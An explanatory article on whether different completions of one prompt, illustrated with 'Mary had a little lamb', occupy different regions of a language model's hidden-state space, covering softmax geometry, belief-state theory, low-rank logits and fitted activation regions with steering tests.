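# Do different completions of one prompt occupy different regions of a language model's representation space?

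## How a prompt becomes a vector and a prediction

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. The text it writes after a prompt is called a completion. Given the prompt "Mary had a little lamb", the model may continue the nursery rhyme ("its fleece was white as snow") or describe a meal ("with mint sauce"). The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers before it picks the next piece. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number, which researchers call the representation space. They have asked whether different completions of one prompt lead into different regions of this space, and whether the region affects what the model writes next.

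Changing the wording of a prompt can change how a language model completes it. In an April 2023 Ars Technica article, "Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up", the journalist Benj Edwards writes that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, usually completes "Mary had a" with "little lamb", probably because its training text contains the rhyme thousands of times. He writes that after "In the hospital, Mary had a", it returns words like "baby" or "series of tests". The programmer Simon Willison (2023), who helped review the article, quotes this passage.

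Edwards changed the prompt, whereas the lamb case keeps the same prompt and changes only the continuation. This is harder to think about because of how a model computes a prediction.

### One prediction, step by step

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. After the prompt "Mary had a little lamb", for example, the probability of "with mint" is the probability of "with" times the probability of "mint" after "Mary had a little lamb with".

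*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models. The model starts with a table that holds one vector, a row of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. It copies the row for "Mary" to position 1, the row for "had" to position 2, and so on up to "lamb" at position 5 (assuming one token per word). At this stage, the vector for "lamb" does not depend on the words around it.

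Then come the layers, each with an attention block and a feedforward block. Positions exchange information only in the attention block, which contains several heads working side by side. At "lamb", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at every position up to and including "lamb", using learned matrices. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, forms a weighted sum of the transformed vectors, and adds the result to the vector at "lamb". The feedforward block works on one position at a time: it passes the vector through a bank of nonlinear units and adds their combined output. For each position, then:

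vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feedforward output

Layers only add to the vector at each position, so one can follow that vector from the first layer to the last. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream and treat it as a channel between layers, where what one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer removes it. They describe attention heads as moving information from one token's stream into another's. The stream at "lamb" can therefore contain a lot of information about "Mary" and "little" by the upper layers.

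A hidden state, also called an activation, is the value of this vector at one position and one layer. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so a five-token prompt produces 160 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, not counting the rows copied in at the start.

The final step uses only one of these, the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. Call it h. A readout matrix W has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a row with h is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

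p(next token) = softmax(W h)

In models such as GPT-2, a normalisation step rescales the last hidden state before W multiplies it, as *VISIT* (2023) describes. The h in the formula therefore stands for the rescaled vector.

### Moving the vector: a toy with two dimensions

Nobody can draw 4,096 dimensions, so take a model whose h has two, and a vocabulary of three tokens. Let the row of W for "its", which leads into the rhyme, be (1, 0). Let the row for "with", which leads to the mint sauce, be (0, 1), and the row for "and" be (0, 0). The score of "its" is then the first coordinate of h, the score of "with" is the second, and "and" always scores 0. At h = (2, 1) the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, and dividing by that total gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The same arithmetic at some other points gives:

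| h | "its" | "with" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| (1, 2) | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| (7, 1) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| (6, 2) | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Moving h from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes the most probable candidate from "its" to "with". Moving h from (7, 1) to (6, 2) is the same step, one unit down in the first coordinate and one up in the second, but it lowers the probability of "its" by less than two percentage points. Both moves still multiply the odds of "with" against "its" by about 7.4. This follows from an identity that *MetaSteer* (2026) reproduces from earlier work by Raina and colleagues. At a given prompt, the gap between the log-probabilities of two candidates equals the dot product of h with the difference between their rows of W. In the toy, that row difference is (−1, 1) in every context.

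So equal distances can correspond to unequal changes in prediction. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that closeness between such vectors should reflect how similar their predictions are, and that straight-line distance is a poor measure of that similarity. They also map a two-dimensional space, colouring each point by its most probable token. A map of the toy example would have three areas. "And" would be most probable where both coordinates are negative, and the diagonal would divide the rest of the plane between "its" and "with".

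A point between two predictions may make a token more likely than it is at either end. At (3, 3), midway between (6, 0) and (0, 6), "and" has a probability of 2.4%, about ten times its probability at either end. Park and colleagues found a much stronger version of this effect in a language model. They moved in a straight line between the vectors for two contexts, one pointing to "Paris" and the other to "Berlin". Near the middle, both cities lost probability, while tokens that suited both contexts, such as "the" and "called", gained it.

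### What happens when a token is appended

Once the network has produced its distribution, software outside the network draws a token from it, or takes the most probable one, and adds that token to the text. If the token is "with", the network then predicts the next one from six tokens instead of five.

The model does not need to recompute the hidden states of earlier tokens when a new one is added. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the hidden states from "Mary" to "lamb" are the same whether "with", "its" or nothing follows. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it, so software can store the keys and values (the projections of past hidden states that attention uses) and reuse them at every later step. The token after "lamb" adds a column of vectors at position 6,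 one per layer. If "mint" comes next, the computation at position 7 uses all six earlier positions as well as its own.

The model therefore carries forward many vectors, and no single point can represent them all. The last h determines the distribution for the next token, but the token after that also depends on the earlier positions, because attention uses their vectors directly.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a standard transformer's next-token distribution is a deterministic function of the residual vectors at all positions, taken at any one layer. Keys and values contain no further information, since fixed matrices compute them from those vectors. The team also transplanted residual vectors between runs on different tasks, at every layer, and measured zero divergence between the patched and original output distributions. This result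 follows from the architecture, so the experiment mainly checks for errors. Their memory figures give a sense of how much a plot of single points leaves out. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, one residual vector takes up 5 KB, while the stored keys and values for one token take up 136 KB.

### One prompt, one set of vectors

All completions of the lamb prompt share the same hidden states up to and including "lamb", whether they continue the rhyme or describe a dinner with mint sauce. This holds even if the rhyme is nearly certain and the dinner has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The hidden state at "lamb" may well contain information about both futures. Theorists speak of a belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden sources or states that could have produced the text so far. Hidden states can differ between completions only once their tokens do.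 If one completion runs "and its fleece was white" and another "and its gravy was thick", they also share the vectors at "and" and "its", and can first differ at "fleece" and "gravy".

 Edwards's hospital prompt is another matter, because there the words before "Mary" differ and the vectors at "Mary" can differ already.

The text and the weights (the model's learned numbers) determine every hidden state, and the hidden states determine the next-token distribution. If a model has written "with mint" and continues with "sauce", any region its hidden states occupy is part of how the words led to "sauce", so it makes no sense to divide the outcome between the words and the region.

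Observing a model as it writes therefore cannot show whether the region a hidden state occupies affects the prediction. Hidden states after "with mint" will always accompany meal-like predictions because the same text produces both, and this correlation would hold even if later layers did not use the feature used to sort the states into regions. To test for an effect, a researcher has to keep the text fixed, edit the hidden states and see how the prediction changes. Changing h after the last layer changes the prediction by arithmetic alone, as in the toy example, whereas an edit in a middle layer shows what the rest of the network does with the change.

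### Different points, separable clusters, stable regions

"The completions are in different regions" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest version of the claim is that different completions occupy different points. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that they almost always do. A transformer's output varies smoothly with its weights, in a technical sense which implies that two given prompts produce the same last-token vector either for all weight settings or for a set of settings so small that random initialisation has zero probability of landing in it. Finding one setting that gives the prompts different vectors rules out the first case. Ordinary training does not move the weights into the small set either. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for instance by giving two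 tokens exactly the same starting vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. A second search was closer to the lamb example. They took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions.

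So different completions do occupy different points, but this is of little interest, because even "with mint sauce" and "with mint jelly" do. A model could map every text to its own point and still scatter completions about the rhyme and about dinner evenly through the space.

To form separable clusters, hidden states from rhyme completions must also lie nearer to one another than to those from meal completions. Whether they do can depend on the layer, the position and the measure of distance. Word identity can also confound the comparison, because the vectors for "fleece" and "mint" would differ even if the hidden states encoded nothing about rhymes or meals.

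*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) defines stable regions as areas where small changes to a hidden state barely affect the network's output, but the output is highly sensitive to such changes at the borders. The area around (7, 1) in the toy example is a little like this, though there the softmax alone keeps the output nearly constant.

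Clusters and stable regions need not coincide. In the toy example, (1.6, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.6) are close together but lie on opposite sides of the line between "its" and "with". Hidden states that are far apart can also yield identical predictions. Many recent models use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which gives the same result for a vector and any positive multiple of it, as Qasim and colleagues note. Where that step precedes the readout, doubling the length of a last-layer hidden state leaves the predictions unchanged.

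### Probes, patching and steering

Three tools recur in research on these claims.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as rhyme or meal, from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run, for example by putting the vector at "lamb" from a restaurant review into a run on the nursery rhyme. If the prediction shifts towards that of the other run while the input tokens stay the same, the vector accounts for at least part of the difference between the two predictions.

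Steering changes hidden states during generation, usually by adding a multiple of a chosen vector, to shift what the model writes. It can also make unrelated tokens more likely. When Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs like "maintain" towards "maintains", the unrelated token "to" gained probability along the way.

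## What theory predicts about the internal state

A text usually leaves open who wrote it and what kind of text it is, and the best guess at the next word depends on both. The hidden states of a model that predicts well should therefore contain some record of how probable each kind of text is. Researchers have used this reasoning to derive exact predictions about how hidden states should be arranged.

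### Two sources for one prompt

Suppose that "Mary had a little lamb" comes from one of two sources: one writes nursery rhymes, the other writes about meals. Given the text so far, each source has its own probability for every possible next token x. Call these p_rhyme(x) and p_meal(x). A reader who does not know which source is at work gives them weights, w_rhyme and w_meal, which add up to one. The best prediction is then the weighted average:

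p(x) = w_rhyme · p_rhyme(x) + w_meal · p_meal(x)

When a token x appears, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of the meal source:

new w_meal = w_meal · p_meal(x) / p(x)

The rule for the rhyme is the same with the names swapped. The table follows the weights through two tokens, with fictional numbers.

| Text | Probability of the new token under the rhyme | Under the meal | Under the mixture | Weight of rhyme | Weight of meal |
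|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "little lamb" | | | | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "... with" | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.049 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| "... with mint" | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.163 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

"With" is forty times as probable under the meal as under the rhyme, so it raises the odds of the meal from 1:9 to 40:9. "Mint" multiplies them by another 2,000. A comma that was equally probable under both would not change the odds.

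"Mint" is much stronger evidence for the meal than "with", but it raises the weight by only 0.18, while "with" raises it by 0.72. A weight cannot exceed one, so texts with strong evidence for the meal all end up with weights close to one. If each new token favoured the meal by only 1.5 to 1, the weight would take eleven tokens to rise from 0.1 to just over 0.9, passing through intermediate values on the way. So if hidden states contain such weights, completions whose words strongly favour one reading will form two tight groups, and completions whose words favour neither reading strongly will be spread out between them. The text would produce this grouping even if the model had no boundary between rhyme and meal.

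The mixture formula has no border between the two sources, because each word's probability changes linearly with the weight. At a meal weight of 0.5, "with" has a probability of 0.205, halfway between its values under the two sources. The mixture would look different if a hidden state stored the logarithm of the odds instead of the weight. Moving that number from −0.5 to 0.5 would raise the meal's weight from 0.38 to 0.62, while moving it from 5 to 6 would raise it only from 0.993 to 0.998. Plotted against the log odds, the probability of "with" would have two plateaus with a slope between them, somewhat like a pair of stable regions.

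Last-layer vectors do not behave like mixture weights. In a mixture, no token can be more probable at an intermediate weight than at both ends. But when Park and colleagues moved between their "Paris" and "Berlin" vectors, "the" and "called" became more probable in the middle than at either end. If a model stores source weights, it probably does so in earlier layers, and later layers convert them into scores.

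### When the source itself moves on

A source also changes as it writes. In a rhyme, for example, a good prediction depends on which line comes next. Theorists describe such a source with a hidden Markov model (HMM), a machine that moves between hidden states and emits one token with each move. The reader sees only the tokens. The belief state then has one probability for each hidden state.

Write the belief as a row of numbers, η. For each token x, a matrix T(x) holds, in row i and column j, the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. After x appears, the new belief is

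η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of x. This is Bayes' rule again, with the machine's own movement included.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a machine that repeatedly outputs a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token they see is a 1. It was either the fixed 1, in which case the random bit comes next, or a random bit that happened to be 1, in which case the fixed 0 comes next. The fixed 1 is twice as probable, so the reader's belief is now 2/3 on "random bit next" and 1/3 on "0 next". If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so a 0 comes next. From then on the reader always knows the state.

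Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about the hidden state. However long the text, this machine leads to only seven points: the three corners, the centre and three on the edges. The arrangement of reachable points is called the belief-state geometry. For another machine, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the points form a fractal, a shape that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Mess3 is a good test because a neural network is unlikely to produce that shape by accident.

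Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 strings and recorded its 64-dimensional last-layer residual vectors. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from these vectors. The regression identified a plane in which the vectors formed the fractal, and it also worked on held-out inputs. When the team shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched the vectors, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

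### Two sources in one network

The lamb example involves both kinds of uncertainty, about which source is writing and about where that source has got to. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), of the research group Simplex, combine the two in a blog post, *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. "Nonergodic" here means that the source stays the same from the start of each text to the end.

They join two HMMs, A and B, into one larger machine. If each has three hidden states, the joint machine has six, and its matrix for each token has a block structure:

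| | to A's states | to B's states |
|---|---|---|
| **from A's states** | T_A(x) | 0 |
| **from B's states** | 0 | T_B(x) |

The zeros mean that a text which starts in A can never cross into B. When the update rule multiplies a belief by this matrix, each block changes as if the other did not exist. Only the division at the end, which makes all six numbers add up to one, connects them. Every belief therefore has the form

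η = (w_A η_A, w_B η_B)

where w_A is the weight of source A and η_A is the belief about A's internal state, assuming that A is the source.

If a meal source's internal belief is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its three entries in the joint belief are (0.05, 0.03, 0.02) at a weight of 0.1 and (0.41, 0.25, 0.16) at a weight of 0.82. The whole triangle of possible beliefs shrinks towards zero as the weight falls, so these entries, plotted for many texts, fill a cone with its tip at zero. The rhyme source has its own cone in other dimensions, and its set of possible beliefs grows as the meal source's shrinks. Ray and colleagues call this telescoping.

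For their experiment they used two Mess3 machines with different settings but the same three tokens, so no single token gives the source away. Each training text began with a start marker and then followed one machine for 127 tokens. A four-layer transformer learned to predict the next token and received no information about sources or beliefs. The team then fitted a linear map from the residual vectors after the third layer to the correct joint beliefs. On texts left out of the fit, R² was about 0.985. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

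An untrained network reached about 0.45, which is high for random weights, presumably because its vectors already reflect recent tokens, and those tokens carry a fair amount of information about the belief. The rise from 0.45 to 0.985 is therefore the fair measure of what training added.

The fitted points formed the two predicted cones. Texts that fit both sources equally well lay in the middle, and texts that clearly fit one source better lay at a tip or on the far face. When Ray and colleagues kept only texts whose source was nearly certain, the vectors occupied fewer dimensions and the other source's cone shrank towards zero. Keeping only late positions had a similar but noisier effect, because even a long text can fit both sources or fit the wrong one better.

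So in this model each of the two sources has its own set of dimensions, rather than its own region in a shared set. A text's representation moves out along one set as it moves back along the other. For the lamb prompt, the completions would shift apart gradually at "with" and be clearly separated by "mint".

The cones appear most cleanly when training starts from unusually small weights. Ray and colleagues point out that a network could also store the information another way, with the source weights in one place and both internal beliefs, at full size, in another. A linear map should recover the products w_A η_A less well from that arrangement, so the high R² is evidence for the cones, at least in this network. But the team did not edit the vectors, so we don't know whether the network uses the cones to predict.

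### Equal predictions, different futures

The joint belief has six probabilities that add up to one, so five of them can vary freely. The next-token prediction covers only three tokens, so only two of its probabilities can vary freely. If a network kept only what it needs to predict the next token, two dimensions would be enough, but all five appeared.

The extra dimensions distinguish texts that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. The machine that repeatedly emits 0, 1 and a random bit is an example. After "01", the reader knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance that the next token is 0 is therefore 50% in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has only a 25% chance of being 0 after "10".

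Shai and colleagues argue that training favours keeping such distinctions, because a difference that does not affect the next token may affect a later one. There is a theorem showing this for recurrent networks, which have to carry all their information about the past in a single state. A transformer can look back at earlier positions and compute the distinction when it becomes relevant, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis for transformers.

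One test used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The network represented these states differently, which it would not do if it stored only next-token predictions. Distances between its representations of the belief states matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

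The team found this geometry only after concatenating the vectors from all layers. No single layer had it, and the last layer represented it poorly, so a map of completions based only on last-layer vectors may miss it. For example, a rhyme and a dinner story may both have reached the end of a sentence, with "The" as the most probable next word. A plot of the last layer might show them together even if they remain separate elsewhere in the network.

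A failed linear regression would not prove that a model lacks beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly but does not represent its beliefs linearly. Trained transformers also deviate from the theory. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate layers form fractals close to, but distinct from, the ideal belief geometry. They attribute the difference to the constraints of the architecture.

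### From toy networks to large models

Each of these networks was trained only on one artificial process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each model with strings of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by 40 different HMMs. The researchers designed 30 of these HMMs themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training and had to learn the rules from the prompt.

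Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regressions on the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. With shuffled or random beliefs, R² was extremely low. The vectors contained more information than the next-token predictions for the machines whose beliefs contain more. For a single Mess3 machine, the next-token probabilities and the beliefs are linear functions of each other, so the theory requires that the vectors contain no extra information, and they contained none.

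Balcells and colleagues then edited only the part of the hidden states that their regressions had linked to beliefs. After their patching and steering edits, the model predicted about as well as it did unedited. Control edits that put an unrelated belief in the same place made its predictions much worse, so later layers do use that part of the vector.

Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a simple program that looks at only the last four or so letters, although its hidden states contained enough information to do better. In the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, some of the effects were weak or absent.

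English is also much more complex than strings of F, Q and V. Nobody has a list of the sources behind a training corpus, and "rhyme" and "meal" are labels that a researcher chooses. Without the true machine, researchers have no correct belief to compare a hidden state with, though sampling many completions and counting how they turn out gives a rough substitute. Shai and colleagues add that the belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store it only in compressed form. The theory does not yet specify which distinctions the compression would lose, and these could include the one between a rhyme and a meal.

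### Many texts, one belief

Belief-state theory groups texts by what they imply about the text that follows. In the machine with seven belief states, for example, infinitely many texts lead to each of the three corners. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), two texts with nearby belief vectors must give similar predictions about everything that follows.

This is compatible with the theorem that different texts almost surely have different hidden states, because a belief is only part of a hidden state. A linear map from hidden states to beliefs discards the rest, so two different vectors can map to the same belief.

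The rest includes the exact wording. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that rebuilds a text from its hidden states at one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, some of them random strings, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. So the vectors after "with mint" identify those words exactly, though they may also contain information about meals.

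An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to predictions, so that two different prompts almost surely give different next-token distributions. An ideal predictor would give identical distributions for two texts that lead to the same belief. A transformer will almost always give slightly different ones, so in practice two texts can share a belief only in the sense that their distributions closely match. Both proofs apply to exact real numbers, whereas computers use rounded ones.

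The theorem also doesn't specify what distance counts as close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.62 in the last. Residual vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer, which by itself increases distances, and the measurement did not sort prompts by topic. The increase therefore doesn't show that texts on different topics, such as rhymes and meals, move apart with depth.

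### Contexts with the same followers

Training can also draw hidden states together. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, studied last-layer vectors when training continues until the loss can fall no further. They show that contexts followed by the same set of tokens in the training text end up with vectors that point in the same direction, even if the tokens follow with different frequencies.

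If a token never follows a context, its ideal probability is zero, but the softmax approaches zero only as the gap between scores grows without limit. Training therefore keeps enlarging the part of the vector h that separates tokens that occur from tokens that don't. Matching the relative frequencies of the tokens that do occur requires only finite gaps between their scores. The gap between two tokens' scores is the dot product of h with the difference between their rows of W.

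A toy example shows how both can hold. Let the vectors for two contexts be (R, 0.35) and (R, −0.35), and let the row for "fleece" minus the row for "wool" be (0, 2). Then "fleece" is about twice as likely as "wool" in the first context and about half as likely in the second, whatever the value of R. The first coordinate gives both words higher logits than all the tokens that never occur. The cosine between the vectors is 0.78 at R = 1 and 0.998 at R = 10, so at R = 10 they point in almost the same direction but still give different predictions.

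Zhao and colleagues checked this on small transformers. One had four layers and was trained on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. In this model, contexts with the same followers had aligned vectors, as did "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She", whose followers are similar. In a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, contexts with no followers in common had vectors with little similarity.

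In the lamb example, this result predicts that contexts will group by which words can come next, rather than by whether they belong to a rhyme or a meal. "Its fleece was" and "its gravy was" belong to different stories, but if many of the same adjectives can follow both, their vectors should be fairly close. "With" and "with mint" should be further apart, even though they belong to the same story, because different words follow them. Contexts on the same topic would form a group only to the extent that the same words can follow them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops this idea using a table of which words follow which contexts. The main directions of variation in the table correspond to broader linguistic concepts.

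The belief account predicts that texts with the same next-token probabilities but different futures have distinct representations, while this one predicts that their representations align. The two accounts may describe different layers. Zhao and colleagues analyse the vectors that go straight into the readout, where the distinctions between futures had largely disappeared in the exclusive-or experiment.

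The result may not fully apply to large models. The proof assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The proof also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that today's leading models do not reach it. In addition, most long contexts in a large corpus occur only once, so they have only one recorded next token. A model's behaviour on those contexts depends on how it generalises, which the analysis does not cover.

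### One vector for whole completions

One can also start from a model's outputs and ask how much information about a prompt they require. For a single next token the answer is known: the last hidden state is enough. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether one vector per prompt could be enough for whole completions. In simplified form, their proposal is

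log p(completion | prompt) ≈ φ(prompt) · ψ(completion)

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here φ turns a prompt into a list of numbers and ψ does the same for a completion. "Mary had a little lamb" would have one vector, "with mint sauce" and "its fleece was white as snow" would have one each, and two dot products would give both log-probabilities.

This proposal was tested on large tables of a model's scores. Each row is a prompt, each column is a continuation paired with a candidate next token, and each cell holds that token's score. If the proposal is right, the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few basic rows. The tables had up to about 10,000 prompts and as many continuations.

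No table had exactly low rank, but a small number of basic rows gave a good approximation. The singular values, which measure how much each further basic row contributes, followed a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b, an open model, α was about 0.536. When α is above 0.5, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so a fixed number of basic rows is enough for a given accuracy however large the table is, whereas the number needed grows with the table when α is below 0.5.

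A value of 0.536 is not far above the threshold, and no one can build the table of all possible prompts, so Golowich and colleagues rely on the exponent α staying about the same as the table grows, as it did over the sizes they tried. The structure appears to come from training. In an untrained OLMo-1b, α was about 0.374, and the low-rank pattern emerged early in training.

Prompts whose rows lie close together tend to have related meanings. This clustering depends on similar predictions about many possible continuations, not just the next token.

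Golowich and colleagues also prove that a model has exactly low rank if and only if a simple machine can reproduce it. The machine keeps a short list of numbers and, when a token arrives, multiplies the list by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. The belief update works similarly, except that an HMM turns its numbers directly into probabilities, while this machine produces scores and passes them through a softmax. An HMM with a few hidden states would therefore have a low-rank table of probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that the scores of modern language models have significantly more structure than the probabilities, which suggests that a plain mixture of a few simple sources does not describe these models well.

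The vector φ comes from the model's outputs, and no layer has to contain it. On this account, "Mary had a little lamb" has one vector, which gives a high score to one completion and a lower score to the other. The prompt is not in a rhyme region or a meal region, and its vector changes only when the next token arrives.

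## Clusters and curved surfaces in activation space

In theory, texts that point strongly to one source should cluster together in representation space, and ambiguous texts should spread out between the clusters. But nobody knows the sources behind ordinary English, so researchers have also fitted geometric shapes directly to hidden states collected from large amounts of text. Some fit a set of regions, each with its own centre, and others fit a smooth curved surface, or manifold. Rhyme and meal completions could lie in different places in either case, but only separate regions could have empty space between them.

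### Fitting regions to activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit a mixture of factor analyzers to the activations of one layer. This statistical model assumes that an activation x in region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, W_k holds a few directions, specific to that region, in which activations near the centre vary, z gives the coordinates along those directions, and ε is noise. In a region of texts about food, for example, μ_k would be the average activation, and one direction might run from meat to desserts. Rotating a region's directions and coordinates together leaves the fit unchanged, so the directions have a definite meaning only as a set.

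Each region has a bell-shaped density p(x | k), stretched along its own directions. Bayes' rule turns these densities into the probability that x belongs to region k, called the region's responsibility for x:

R_k(x) = π_k p(x | k) / (π_1 p(x | 1) + … + π_K p(x | K))

where π_k is the share of all activations that belong to region k. This is the calculation that weighed the rhyme source against the meal source, with positions in place of words. The responsibilities add up to one, and the activation goes to the region with the largest.

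The team fitted twelve mixtures to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used two layers of each model, about one third and two thirds of the way through the network, and fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to each layer. Every region had ten directions. Each mixture learned from 100 million activations on The Pile, a large text collection, without labels for what the texts were about. The centres were initialised with K-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. Gradient descent then adjusted all the parameters to make the activations as probable as possible.

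### Regions for themes and regions for words

Some of the resulting regions cover a broad theme, such as one in Llama that contains film and television genres. Moving an activation towards the centre of that region makes tokens such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and moving it along one of the region's directions makes "detective" and "espionage" more likely. Other regions are narrow, such as one centred on the single token "National", where the directions separate sports leagues from official committees.

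Shafran and colleagues counted narrow and broad regions by having GPT-5-mini read 25 typical contexts from each region in a sample. It labelled a region narrow if the contexts shared a token or a fixed phrase, and broad if they used a range of tokens within one theme. Three people also labelled 29 regions, and they agreed with each other and with GPT-5-mini on every one.

As the number of regions grew, most of Gemma's regions became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000 regions. Gemma's activations therefore tend to group by token, while Llama's tend to group by theme. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may contribute, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

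So the answer for the lamb prompt may depend on the model. In Gemma, the hidden state at "white" might fall into a region for that word whether the completion is about fleece or white wine. In Llama, the two states would be more likely to fall into different regions.

A theme can also extend over several regions, so a border between two regions doesn't always separate two subjects. A language model compared each of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two did in 36%, and all three did in 20%. For instance, regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

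### Testing the regions by intervention

Regions might describe activations well without affecting what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues tested this in two ways and compared their method with sparse autoencoders, the most widely used tool for decomposing activations. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of directions from one large dictionary and is trained to keep the number of directions in each sum small. It uses the same dictionary everywhere in the space, whereas the mixture gives each region its own directions.

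The first test, localization, asks whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given piece of information. Researchers patch in that part from another input and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The information was either an attribute of a place, such as its continent, or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. These are the accuracies in percent:

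| Information | Gemma, sparse autoencoder | Gemma, regions | Llama, sparse autoencoder | Llama, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

For this test, the team fitted new, smaller mixtures to the benchmark's own training texts, which may have improved the results. The best supervised method still reached about 92% on answer position in both models.

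These scores are weaker evidence for regions than they seem. Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyzer to all the activations, without dividing them into regions. It matched the mixture on continent, language and country, but scored only about 35% on answer position in both models. In Gemma, the region centres without their local directions scored 39% on answer position, so there, at least, the mixture needed both its regions and the directions inside them.

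The second test was steering, and it is close to the lamb case because it starts many completions from one prompt, "I think that". The team moved the hidden state part of the way towards a region's centre:

new x = (1 − α) x + α μ_k

They tried 15 values of α, sampled eight completions at each, and had a language model rate how well the text matched the region's theme and how fluent it was. They combined the two ratings and used the score from the best value of α. In Gemma, the median score for region centres was roughly twice that for sparse autoencoder directions. In Llama it was about a third higher, though the earlier layer lowered the average.

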